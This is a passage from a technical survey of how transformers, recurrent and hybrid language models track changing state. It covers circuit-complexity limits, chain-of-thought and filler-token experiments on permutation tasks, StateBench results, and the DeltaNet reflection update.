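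A true finite-state machine would do the same thing at every step, so it would work on lists of any length. This model, trained on lists of up to 20 permutations, became unreliable on longer ones. It wrote a fully correct chain for 99% of lists of 20, 53% of lists of 23 and no lists of 30. The match between active neurons and the correct product also worsened sharply after step 20, though Zhang and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause of the failure.

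### Skipped and wrong steps

Zhang and colleagues then randomly omitted running products from the training chains. Probes at the final position could now read the next three products, with later products appearing in later layers. When the researchers suppressed the first of these, the second almost disappeared. The model was applying permutations one at a time across its layers, the sequential method that Li and colleagues did not find in models without a chain.

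These models learned to skip steps, but He and colleagues' models, which were trained on chains that showed only every k-th product, did no better than chance. A likely reason is that random omissions leave many single steps in the training data, so a model can learn those first and then combine them.

The model uses the latest product in the chain to compute the next, so an error in an earlier product had almost no effect. When the latest product was wrong, accuracy on the next fell to 0.017, the chance level for 60 possible products. Training on chains that contained such errors raised this accuracy to 0.896. The retrained model attended to the position just before the wrong token, where its vectors still held the correct product, and blocking that connection removed the improvement.

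After this training, the written token is no longer the only way a running product can reach the next step. If researchers edit one step of a chain and the answer stays the same, they cannot conclude that the model ignored its chain, because it may have recovered the original value from a nearby vector.

### Models reading ordinary text

These models were all trained on permutations, and a general language model reading a story may work differently. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested pretrained models on descriptions of people putting objects into boxes, removing them or moving them between boxes. At the last token of the question in CodeLlama-13B, probes for whether an object was in the queried box were almost 90% accurate. Probes for the location of every mentioned object, across all the boxes, stayed below 30%. Earlier layers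 did not show the box's earlier contents, which they would have shown if the model applied the changes one after another.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant facts in parallel, only after the question appears. They suspect this works because the text names each object that moves. A swap specifies only positions, so a model must track where item A was to determine what happened to it.

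Chains of thought in pretrained models are also harder to interpret than a list of running products. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether patching in a single vector from a chain of thought recovers the answer. With Qwen 2.5 7B, this worked for 56% of vectors on true-or-false expressions but only 7% on a puzzle about tracking seven shuffled objects. A low figure is expected if most vectors come from steps before the final order is known, but a patch can also fail because the model cannot use the vector in its new position.

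## Tests of large language models

Tests of large language models measure the systems people use, but they are harder to interpret than experiments on small models. Researchers usually don't know what data a commercial model was trained on. The model may also generate hidden reasoning tokens before its visible answer, or run code. A few lines of Python can track any number of swaps. A wrong answer is evidence about the single-pass limit only if the model used no reasoning tokens or tools. If it wrote out its steps and still got the wrong order, it made a mistake in applying a method that works in theory, and the circuit theorem does not cover such mistakes.

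### Swaps with reasoning on and off

Early tests used short lists of changes to everyday objects. *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) tested whether Flan-T5, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could infer a final state from an English description of a starting state and a series of changes. The 2022 benchmark BIG-Bench Hard included stories in which a few people swap objects. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that prompts with written reasoning let the model Codex beat human raters on 17 of that benchmark's 23 tasks.

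Some newer models can track hundreds of swaps if they reason first. Dai and Fan tested 33 models that predate GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. In their task, four coloured objects start at four locations, and each line of the prompt swaps the objects at two locations. The model must say where one of the objects in the last swap ended up, so a guess is right 25% of the time. Dai and Fan disabled tools, limited the output to 8,192 tokens, and estimated the longest list of swaps for which each model was right more than half the time.

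| Model | Swaps tracked, reasoning off | Swaps tracked, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | about 300 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7 | about 300 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | at least 700 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 131 | at least 328 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 550 |

Reasoning increased the number of swaps that models could track for 12 of the 13 models that Dai and Fan tested in both modes, by a median factor of 4.6. Many of the figures with reasoning are imprecise; for GPT-5.4, the plausible range is 8 to 950 swaps. The output budget, which allows about 27 tokens per swap on a list of 300 swaps, also limited eleven runs, so those models might have tracked more swaps with more tokens.

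Models that lost track of the object could still read the prompt. At and beyond the estimated limits, they correctly named the last swap 89% of the time, and they found the object 96% of the time if the prompt stated the final arrangement. When they had to work out the arrangement themselves, accuracy beyond the limit was 20%, about chance.

The circuit bound does not explain why some models tracked only four swaps without reasoning, because it puts no limit on tracking four items. The higher figures without reasoning also need some caution, because some models may have written out steps in their visible replies. Dai and Fan told the models to return only a number but accepted replies that described the swaps first, as long as the last number was correct.

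Other tests show that reasoning does not make current models reliable. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tested whether language models can simulate an environment and report its new configuration. With reasoning on, seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the correct configuration at least 99% of the time when nothing changed, but 19% to 25% of the time when something did. *PermuFormer* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 150 problems about permutations of 5, 8 or 11 items, with no tools and no token limit. Accuracy was only moderate, although Gemini sometimes used more than 10,000 tokens on one question. The problems were in an unfamiliar notation, which may have made them harder.

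### The four levels of StateBench

StateBench covers a wider range of tracking tasks and much longer lists. Jackson Petty, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal presented it in November 2026 in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. Its four levels look like this in code:

| Level | Typical line of code | What determines the final value of x |
|---|---|---|
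| Immutable assignment | `x <- 4`, always with the same value | Any assignment to x |
| Reassignment | `x <- 7` | The last assignment to x |
| Self-reference | `x <- (x + 3) mod N` | The last new value and every increment since |
| Swap by reference | `TMP <- x; x <- y; y <- TMP` | The order of the swaps and the values they moved |

For each problem, the researchers generate a list that mixes swaps with assignments of new values, then derive the other three versions from it. They replace each swap with an increment for the self-reference version and with the value it would have copied for the reassignment version. For immutable assignment, they replace every assignment with the variable's initial value. All four versions have the same number of variables, with changes in the same places, so those features cannot explain differences in accuracy.

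The lists contain up to 64,000 changes, with a median of 49, and have 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables. Only lists with 8 or 16 variables can be as hard as S5, because swaps of two or four variables generate solvable groups. The temporary variable does not act as an extra item, because copying a value into it overwrites the old one.

Petty and colleagues also proved that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, log-precision transformers with an idealized form of attention can solve exactly those finite-state tasks whose groups are all solvable. These include the first three levels of this hierarchy at every length, but not swaps of five or more variables.

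### Models trained on StateBench

The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on lists of 8 to 256 changes and tested them on lists up to 250 times as long. They compared transformers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent architecture that carries a fixed-size memory from one token to the next, and with hybrids of the two.

Transformers learned immutable assignment and reassignment well at the training lengths, but their accuracy fell on longer lists. The drop came at about ten times the training length with rotary position information, a common way of encoding word order, and immediately beyond the training length without explicit position information. Transformers did not fully learn swaps even at the training lengths.

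The recurrent models handled the first three levels perfectly, including on longer lists. They also learned swaps perfectly at the training lengths, and the better of two variants kept working up to about ten times those lengths. The hybrids behaved much like their recurrent parts.

The transformers' results on swaps are consistent with the circuit bound, but the bound cannot explain their failure on long lists of immutable assignments, where the model only has to find any one assignment to the variable. Some of the gap between transformers and recurrent models must therefore come from how well their learned solutions generalize to longer lists.

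### Open and frontier models on StateBench

Petty and colleagues then tested models trained on general text. The largest open models were Olmo 3, a transformer with seven billion parameters, and a hybrid of the same size. These models chose among five candidate final states, so random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. The frontier models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) had to write out the final state.

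| Level | Open models with seven billion parameters | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable assignment | High accuracy | Strong |
| Reassignment | About 90%, then falling with length | Strong |
| Self-reference | Not reliably solved | Falls to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 input tokens |
| Swap by reference | Chance at every length | Falls to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 input tokens |

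Each open model's score is its best across six formats, which presented the same list as, for example, computer code, instructions for painting cubes, or people moving between rooms. Format mattered a great deal. On immutable assignment, small models were almost perfect when the changes were sentences about "magic numbers" scattered through unrelated prose, but close to chance when the changes were edits to spreadsheet cells.

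The open models performed at chance even on the shortest lists, which had about eight swaps. Three rounds of merging are enough for eight swaps, so a shortage of layers probably doesn't explain the failure. The models had no specific training on the task and apparently never learned a method for it.

The meaning of the frontier results depends on whether the models could reason in tokens. Petty and colleagues call them reasoning models but do not give their reasoning or tool settings. The model table on Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page lists thinking as always on for Claude Opus 5.5, with medium effort as the default, so at least that model could write intermediate steps. Whether the GPT-6 models could do so is less clear. Users could set the reasoning effort of the earlier GPT-5.6 models anywhere from none to maximum, according to *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's developer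 forum. If GPT-6 has a similar setting, its results could come from anything between direct answers and long chains of thought.

Claude Opus 5.5 also had room to write out its steps at the lengths where accuracy collapsed. Anthropic gives its maximum output as 128,000 tokens, at least twice the length of an input of 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. The limit would become a serious obstacle only on much longer lists, since a list of 64,000 changes would leave two tokens per change. The model may have written only a short chain of thought, or a long one with an error in it, so the result does not show that the architecture cannot do the task.

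The four models probably did not run code successfully, because a correct program would give the right answer at any length. They may still have had access to tools, since a model might have to copy thousands of changes into its program and could make a mistake.

The pattern across levels also differs from the circuit bound's prediction, which separates swaps from the other three levels. The frontier models did well on the first two levels and failed on the last two. This split matches another property that Petty and colleagues measured, sensitivity, which is the share of steps at which altering a variable could change the final output. Median sensitivity is 0.08 for the first two levels, 0.76 for self-reference and 0.75 for swaps. Most mistakes in a list of reassignments disappear when the variable gets a new value, while a mistake in a list of increments or swaps usually persists to the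 end.

Sensitivity also varies in real programs. In samples from CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, many programs had very low sensitivity and many others very high. The harder levels are therefore relevant to real code, even if many programs need only the easier kinds of tracking.

### Rotations with Qwen3

He and colleagues tested four open Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, directly on A5 while controlling the chain of thought. They described the 60 members of A5 as orientations of an object, with names such as "Upright-North". The prompt gave a starting orientation, a list of 4 to 16 rotations, and a table for each rotation showing where every orientation would end up. The model had to name the final orientation, so guessing would be right 1/60 of the time, or about 0.017.

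The researchers gave each model 200 problems at each length. In one version, the model wrote a chain of thought of up to 2,048 tokens and then had to answer. In another, they replaced the finished chain with the same number of filler tokens before asking for the answer. They also tried smaller token limits, including zero.

With chain of thought, Qwen3-32B scored 0.62 on lists of four rotations and 0.29 on lists of eight, while the smallest model scored 0.12 on lists of four. Without a chain, or with filler in its place, no model scored above 0.030 (six correct answers out of 200) at any list length. Chain of thought helped only when the token limit was at least 512.

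He and colleagues present the drop to chance as confirmation of their necessity theorem. But they also ran the experiment with the two solvable control groups from their small-model tests. These are the results for Qwen3-32B with its chain:

| Number of rotations | A5 | 60-hour clock | Four items plus a five-hour clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
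| 16 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

When filler replaced the chain of thought, accuracy on all three groups was between 0.01 and 0.03. In theory, one pass can solve both control groups at any length. The construction by Petty and colleagues needs 32 layers for either group and assumes idealized attention. If the circuit bound had caused the failure on A5, the models should have done better on the controls.

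He and colleagues report that they expected almost no drop on the solvable groups and were wrong. Their theorem gives only an upper limit on accuracy without a chain, so it allows this result but does not explain it.

The names of the orientations probably made the controls harder, because all three groups used the same names and only the tables differed. To treat the orientations as hours on a clock, a model would have had to work out from the tables which orientation corresponds to which hour. Stepping through the list is a more obvious method, and He and colleagues conclude that the models used it for all three groups.

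A simpler control removes this difficulty. The researchers described a coin that someone either flips or leaves alone at each step, and asked which side was up at the end. When filler replaced their chains of thought, the models were right only about half the time, even after four steps. A single pass can count up to four flips, and small transformers with two or four layers could track more than four members of A5 after training. Qwen3's failures on such short lists must therefore come from what the models learned or how they responded to the prompt.

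With its chain, Qwen3 scored 0.62 on four rotations and 0.29 on eight, which would mean that 86% to 89% of steps were correct if mistakes at different steps were independent. Each step requires finding the right entry in a table of 60 unfamiliar names, so mistakes are easy to make. The token limit may also have lowered the scores, because the models had to answer after 2,048 tokens whether or not they had finished. At these lengths, an unfinished chain or an ordinary mistake is a more likely cause of the fall in accuracy on longer lists than the depth theorem, to which He and colleagues relate it.

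### Erasing and shuffling chains in mathematics

He and colleagues also altered chains of thought on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for high-school students. They used Qwen3-32B and three smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The larger models could think for up to 16,384 tokens and the smaller ones for up to 8,192. The researchers then edited the chain and made the model answer immediately.

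Replacing the chain of thought with filler reduced accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.52 to 0.60, depending on the model. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 0.82 on AIME 2024 and by 0.69 on AIME 2025. Random tokens, repeated copies of the question and an empty chain had similar effects. The models still solved 13% to 33% of the MATH-500 problems without their chains, and the largest model solved the most.

These experiments show that the models rely heavily on the content of their chains of thought. Another transformer of the same depth might still be able to solve the problems in one pass, since nobody knows the best accuracy a shallow circuit could reach on either benchmark. The proof about S5 does not apply directly to the scores, because it concerns lists that grow without limit and the benchmarks have none.

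Reinforcement learning did not remove this reliance on the chain of thought. He and colleagues repeated the tests on 19 versions of Qwen3, some trained with rewards for correct answers and others with random rewards. One eight-billion-parameter model trained with random rewards scored 0.695 on MATH-500 with its chain of thought and 0.280 with filler in its place. The researchers excluded three other versions because their final answers did not depend on the chain.

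Keeping only the beginning of the chain gives a clue to when the answer becomes available. For Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose along with the share of problems whose correct answer already appeared in the part that remained:

| Part of the chain kept | Accuracy | Correct answer already in the text |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 0.133 | 0.158 |
| First 50% | 0.333 | 0.383 |
| First 75% | 0.600 | 0.683 |

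This fits the locality theorem, under which a model can read its answer from a finished chain in one pass. The match is only imperfect evidence that the model copied a stated answer, because AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000 and a small number can appear in a calculation by chance.

The models could also read the answer when the sentences around it were out of order. Shuffling the sentences of a chain of thought changed accuracy by at most 0.045 for all four models. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy about as much as deleting the chain, although the correct answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled texts.

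He and colleagues argue that the token shuffle has this effect because the model would have to put the tokens back in order, which takes more serial work than one pass allows. But shuffling also destroys information. A sentence that states the answer identifies the number that matters, while a jumble of tokens may contain hundreds of numbers with nothing to distinguish them. Many different texts could have produced the same jumble, so even a much longer computation might not recover the original. Their own two transformers had identical chains but reacted in opposite ways to shuffling, which is another reason not to treat the lost accuracy as a measure of serial work.

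## Filler tokens, repeated layers and recurrent models

A chain of thought gets past the single-pass limit, but it is slow because the model must finish each token before starting the next. Other designs are meant to avoid writing out every step. Filler tokens add positions, repeated layers add depth, and recurrent models carry a memory from one token to the next.

### Filler tokens add width

Filler tokens are extra tokens with fixed content, such as a row of dots. If a hundred dots follow the eight swaps in the example, each layer computes a hundred more vectors, each of which can draw on all eight swaps. But the dots contain no intermediate orders and add no layers, so the model still can't do more steps in a row.

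Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, argue that a fixed-depth, log-precision transformer remains within TC0 when it is given filler tokens. The circuit that imitates the transformer has constant depth and a number of gates that is polynomial in the input length. Adding n² dots to n swaps, for example, makes the input n + n² tokens long. The circuit then needs more gates, but their number is still polynomial in n, and the depth stays the same. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no polynomial number of dots lets such a model track five items at every length.

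Dots can help with problems that split into many independent calculations. In the 3SUM task, the inputs are short strings of digits, and the model must decide whether any three of them add up to zeros, digit by digit and without carrying. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because 10, 73 and 27 add up to 00. A model can use one dot for each pair of inputs, and no dot's calculation depends on another's. At the dot for 73 and 27, the model computes their sum, 90, in one layer. In the next layer, it looks for an input that turns 90 into 00 and finds 10. At the final position, it then checks whether there was a match at any dot.

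Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on 3SUM. It reached 100% accuracy with dots, but its accuracy was low without them, even after five times as many training steps. The model learned to use the dots only when its training data also included chains that listed the pair sums in a fixed order, one for each dot. It did not learn to use them from chains in which later steps depended on earlier results.

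At the time, commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens on common benchmarks. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) later found that frontier-scale models carry out multi-step calculations over filler tokens. This is compatible with the TC0 bound, since a model's layers can perform a limited number of steps.

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) shows that a log-precision transformer with polynomially many filler tokens can compute everything in TC0, even if its width grows only as log n. In the construction, each filler token stands for one gate or one wire of a circuit, and two transformer layers reproduce one level of gates. The first layer copies the gates' values onto the wires, and the second adds up the inputs to each gate. The transformer therefore needs more filler tokens for a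 wider circuit and more layers for a deeper one.

For constant-precision models, they also proved, without assuming any conjecture, that dots cannot replace layers. For any number of layers, some deeper models can compute functions that no model with that many layers can, even if the shallower model is given any polynomial number of dots.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) reaches the same TC0 result for transformers with idealized attention and the same weights at every input length. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that such results hold for several types of attention and several vector sizes, as long as each vector can store enough information to identify a position.

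Filler may also make counting easier to learn. London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers to find the parity of strings of 20 to 300 bits. With only the answer as a training target, no model beat chance at any length, so they added hints by training the j-th filler dot to predict whether the string contained at least j ones, which is how majority gates count. On long strings, models with dots and hints did better than models without dots, which fell to chance by 100 bits.

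Part of the gain came from each dot being able to attend to the whole string, whereas in an ordinary model only the last position can. When the researchers let every position attend to the whole string, models without dots stayed nearly perfect up to about 200 bits. The hints also differed, in that ordinary models had to predict the parity of each prefix, which may be harder to learn than a count.

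None of this settles how much filler could help on short lists of permutations. In tests on A5, He and colleagues replaced finished chains of thought with filler after training, so the models had no chance to learn to use the filler.

### Repeated layers add depth

A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same block of layers several times, which adds depth without adding parameters. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) proved that a single layer can compose n elements of any finite group, including S5, if the model repeats it log₂ n times, rounded up.

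In each loop, position i fetches the permutations at positions 2i − n − 1 and 2i − n, and replaces its own with the result of doing the first and then the second. If either number is zero or negative, the model fetches the permutation that moves nothing from a token at the start. With eight swaps, position 8 combines positions 7 and 8, position 7 combines 5 and 6, position 6 combines 3 and 4, and position 5 combines 1 and 2. Each entry below shows what the permutation at that position does to ABCDE:

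| After loop | Position 5 | Position 6 | Position 7 | Position 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BCADE | EBDCA | CEADB | AECBD |
| 2 | ABCDE | ABCDE | ECDAB | CBAED |
| 3 | ABCDE | ABCDE | ABCDE | DCEBA |

Two attention heads fetch the permutations, and their product is looked up by the feedforward network, which has one unit for each of the 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs. Processing a list of a million swaps takes twenty loops and vectors of only 84 entries.

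The position information in this construction depends on n, so each length needs a slightly different model. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, for any problem that threshold circuits of logarithmic depth can solve, a single looped transformer can handle every length with polynomially many filler tokens and about log n loops. These problems include all of NC1.

The number of loops has to grow with the length of the list. A three-layer block that always runs ten times is a 30-layer transformer with repeated weights, so the original circuit argument still applies. *Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that a model with a constant number of loops stays within TC0 even with filler tokens.

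The same reasoning applies to latent steps, in which a model feeds a vector back to its first layer instead of a written token. Ten passes through a 32-layer model make a path of at most 320 layers, however long the list is. Latent steps can get past the limit only if their number grows with the list. Saunshi and colleagues proved that m loops can imitate m steps of chain of thought, one loop per token. That method takes as many serial steps as the chain, whereas merging in pairs needs only about log₂ n loops.

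Their experiments suggest that looping helps with some kinds of reasoning more than with memory. They trained language models on 250 billion tokens of text and compared average accuracy on three groups of tasks:

| Model | Factual questions from memory | Math word problems | Values of variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate layers | 11.2% | 29.3% | 47.5% |
| 12 layers, run once | 8.2% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
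| 12 layers, run twice | 9.3% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| 4 layers, run six times | 6.7% | 24.8% | 56.9% |

Nearly all the gain in the last column, which seems close to state tracking, came from problems that give the variable's value directly. When the value came from another variable, the four-layer looped model was right about 25% of the time, compared with 23% for the 24-layer model. These results therefore do not show that looping taught the models to follow longer chains of changes.

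### Why S4 and Mamba have the same limit

A recurrent network reads a list from left to right and updates a memory of fixed size after each token. To track five items, the memory only has to hold their current order, so a one-layer network can handle a list of any length. The drawback is that a standard recurrent network applies a nonlinear function at every step, so during training it has to finish the 999th update before starting the 1,000th.

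State-space models, a family that includes S4 and Mamba, avoid this with a linear update:

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ

Here h is the memory, x is the vector for the current token, and A and B are matrices. Two updates in a row merge into one update of the same form, so an associative scan can process n tokens in about log₂ n rounds.

In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 and Mamba are nevertheless confined to TC0. If the memory starts at zero, it is a sum after i tokens, in which the contribution of token j is

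AᵢAᵢ₋₁ … Aⱼ₊₁Bⱼxⱼ.

Majority gates can compute the sum, so the question is whether a shallow circuit can compute the products of the A matrices. For both models it can:

- S4 uses the same A for every token, so each product is a power of one matrix. TC0 circuits can compute such powers.
- Mamba's A depends on the token but is diagonal, which means that it multiplies each entry of the memory by a separate number and never mixes entries. Each product is therefore a set of ordinary multiplications, which TC0 circuits can also do.

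Swaps need a matrix that depends on the token and also moves values between entries. Merrill and colleagues built a variant of S4 with such matrices, IDS4, and proved that one layer can do any finite-state task. They then trained it alongside other architectures to predict every running product, and recorded the smallest number of layers that reached 90% accuracy on whole lists:

| Architecture | Layers needed on A5 as lists get longer |
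|---|---|
| Recurrent network | One at every length tested |
| IDS4 | One at every length tested |
| S4 and Mamba | Increasing |
| Transformer | Increasing, and at least as many as S4 or Mamba |

S4, Mamba and transformers also needed more layers on longer lists from the solvable group that combines permutations of four items with addition on a five-hour clock. The circuit bound does not explain this. Merrill and colleagues suggest that these architectures either cannot express a constant-depth solution or have trouble learning one. For transformers, learning now seems the more likely problem, because *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that transformers with idealized attention can solve every solvable case.

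### A swap as a reflection

DeltaNet is a recurrent design with a linear update that mixes entries. Its memory is a matrix H, and each token changes it to

(I − βkkᵀ)H + βkvᵀ.

The model computes the unit vector k, the vector v and the number β from the token. The matrix I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, multiplies the part of the memory along k by 1 − β and leaves the part perpendicular to k unchanged, so 1 − β is an eigenvalue of the matrix.

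In the original design, β lies between 0 and 1, so the update can shrink or erase the part along k. If β can go up to 2, the eigenvalue can reach −1, which reverses that part, as a mirror does. Swapping two entries is a reflection of this kind.

Let e₁ be the vector with 1 in its first place and zeros elsewhere, and e₂ the vector with 1 in its second place. To swap the first two entries, set β = 2, v = 0 and k = (e₁ − e₂)/√2. In the first two rows and columns, 2kkᵀ has 1 on the diagonal and −1 off it. Subtracting this from the identity gives

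| 0 | 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |

This block exchanges the two entries, and the other three stay where they are.

One column of the memory can hold the order of the five items, with A to E written as 1 to 5. ABCDE is then h = (1, 2, 3, 4, 5). The dot product of k and h is (1 − 2)/√2 = −1/√2, so 2k(kᵀh) = (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Subtracting this from h gives (2, 1, 3, 4, 5), or BACDE. The next updates work in the same way:

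| Swap | Direction k | Memory afterwards | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 2) | (e₁ − e₂)/√2 | (2, 1, 3, 4, 5) | BACDE |
| (2 3) | (e₂ − e₃)/√2 | (2, 3, 1, 4, 5) | BCADE |
| (1 5) | (e₁ − e₅)/√2 | (5, 3, 1, 4, 2) | ECADB |
| (3 4) | (e₃ − e₄)/√2 | (5, 3, 4, 1, 2) | ECDAB |

After all eight swaps, the memory is (4, 3, 5, 2, 1), which is DCEBA. With β = 1, the first update would instead replace 1 and 2 with their average, giving (1.5, 1.5, 3, 4, 5), and the model could no longer distinguish A from B.

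One DeltaNet layer can do one reflection per token, which is enough to track a list of swaps. *DeltaProduct* (2025) explains that a 5-cycle takes four swaps, so DeltaNet needs more layers when the 5-cycle arrives as a single token.

The change to DeltaNet only multiplies β by 2. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) also extended the range of Mamba's eigenvalues, without adding computation. Negative factors let Mamba track whether a light switch is on or off, because each flip can multiply an entry of its state by −1. But its matrices are still diagonal, so the TC0 limit still applies. The extended Mamba was also worse than the original at predicting text in coding and mathematics.

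### Tracking swaps in code

*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether DeltaNet learns to track permutations from ordinary next-token prediction. The training texts were records of Python sessions in which commands rearranged the values of five variables and print statements occasionally showed some of those values. Printing all five at once would have let the model predict later output without using anything before that print.

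Three models with 280 million parameters each were trained on 15,000 of these records, with 8 to 64 commands per record: a transformer, DeltaNet with its original range of β, and DeltaNet with the extended range. Only the extended DeltaNet learned to track the variables reliably, and it did so with all five random seeds. It also worked on longer records and with print statements farther apart than in training.

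The trained model seems to use the reflection. One head in its twelfth layer set β close to 2 for most tokens, which no other head in the network did consistently. Scaling that head's β back towards the original range sharply reduced accuracy, while doing the same to any other head in that layer made no difference. The commands were arbitrary permutations rather than single swaps, but one head could probably handle them because each command takes several tokens, which allows several reflections.

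Siems and colleagues also trained an existing transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, on records with 64 commands. When the commands were swaps, accuracy fell quickly as the print statements became less frequent. When they were arbitrary permutations, the model never learned the task.

### Olmo Hybrid

A recurrent model has a memory of fixed size, so it has trouble copying or recalling details from a long text. Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention. In 2026, the Allen Institute for AI and its partners released Olmo Hybrid, a seven-billion-parameter version of the transformer Olmo 3. Three quarters of its layers use Gated DeltaNet, a form of DeltaNet whose memory can also fade, and the rest use full attention. The Gated DeltaNet layers use the extended range of β.

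In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues proved that combining the two kinds of layer makes it possible to do some tasks related to running code that neither kind can do alone. For instance, a program that swaps pointers and then reads a value from a long list requires both tracking and recall.

The hybrid also learned ordinary language tasks from less data. It matched Olmo 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, after 49% fewer training tokens. Both models then went through mid-training, a later stage on selected data, and scored as follows:

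| Test group | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General questions | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 36.6 | 43.1 |

The gains were less uniform before mid-training, when the hybrid scored lower on code (17.1 against 19.6) and general questions. RULER tests how well models use long inputs. When both models were adapted to long texts with the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9 on RULER at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. Another method raised the hybrid's score to 85.0. Olmo 3 scored higher at 4,000 tokens.

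It is uncertain whether state tracking caused these gains. Most multiple-choice questions do not involve long lists of changes, and the comparison replaced a whole type of layer, so it cannot isolate the effect of negative eigenvalues. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the link is not obvious. They offer a theory in which a model that can express more tasks learns faster overall, even on tasks unrelated to the additional ones it can express. Other hybrids, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, use Gated DeltaNet without the extended range. The right architecture also does not guarantee state tracking, since an open seven-billion-parameter hybrid did no better than chance on StateBench's swaps.

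### When looking things up is enough

Transformers often search the earlier text for what they need instead of tracking a state. Mozer and colleagues give the example of a game in which a model is asked to think of a number and answer "higher" or "lower" to each guess. The model doesn't need to choose a number, because it can look back at its earlier answers and give a new answer consistent with them. The same approach works for the story in which Anna moves from room to room. Many everyday questions about the state of things can be answered this way, which is a good argument for keeping attention.

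Lists of swaps leave less room for this strategy. To find where A ends up in the eight-swap example, a model can skip every swap that does not involve A's current position. A moves to position 2, then 3, 4 and 5, so only four of the eight swaps matter. But the model cannot find the next relevant swap until it has computed where the last one put A. A random swap among five positions has a two-in-five chance of involving any given position, so the number of dependent searches still grows in proportion to the length of the list.

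Mozer and colleagues argue that people keep track of such changes automatically and that models should be able to do so without writing out each step. They think looping does not achieve this, because any fixed number of loops is eventually too few. They favour models that carry information forward from one token to the next.

### The price of recurrence in training

A transformer with 32 layers can process all the tokens of a training document in 32 successive stages, whatever the document's length, but a nonlinear recurrent network needs 8,192 successive updates for a document of 8,192 tokens. Graphics processors are fast because they do many calculations at once, so training a recurrent network this way may leave most of their capacity unused. Mozer and colleagues conclude that a model can't be trained in parallel across the sequence if it tracks a state indefinitely with an arbitrary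 update rule.

Each swap can be written as a matrix, so a recurrent model can track permutations without an arbitrary update rule. An associative scan can process 8,192 DeltaNet updates in 13 rounds, which allows the model to be trained in parallel, although each merge combines whole matrices instead of single numbers.

The restriction to linear updates matters when some changes are hidden. Suppose a program swaps two variables with probability one half and then prints one of them. After the possible swap, a model that tracks probabilities should have (½, ½) in memory. The printed value rules out one order and leaves (½, 0), which the model should rescale to (1, 0). A linear update can remove the impossible order but can't do this rescaling, because the right factor depends on what is already in memory. Without rescaling, the remaining number would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 10⁻³⁰, after 100 rounds.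 Siems and colleagues show that the natural linear representation of such probabilities can shrink exponentially in this way, while a nonlinear network can rescale at every step.

As a compromise, some designs process a block of tokens in parallel and then pass a state to the next block. With blocks of 32 tokens, a document of 8,192 tokens needs 256 successive steps. But a transformer still has to combine all the swaps within each block in one pass, so its number of layers limits the block length.

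## What the extra tokens cost and what follows

An ordinary transformer can follow 1,000 swaps by writing down the order of the items after each swap. If each step takes ten tokens, say five letters and some punctuation, the chain of thought is 10,000 tokens. The model must run 10,000 forward passes one after another to write it, whereas a direct one-token answer takes a single pass.

### Delay, price and computation

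Speeds and prices vary between models, so the round figures here are only illustrative. At 100 tokens per second and $10 per million generated tokens, the chain takes 100 seconds and costs ten cents. Time and cost both grow in proportion to the number of swaps, so a million swaps would take about 28 hours and cost $100.

Chain of thought increases the number of sequential steps far more than the amount of arithmetic. Suppose the input list uses five tokens per swap, so 1,000 swaps take 5,000 tokens. A model that answers directly processes these tokens in parallel. With a chain of thought, it processes 15,000 tokens in total, only three times as many, but it must generate 10,000 of them one at a time.

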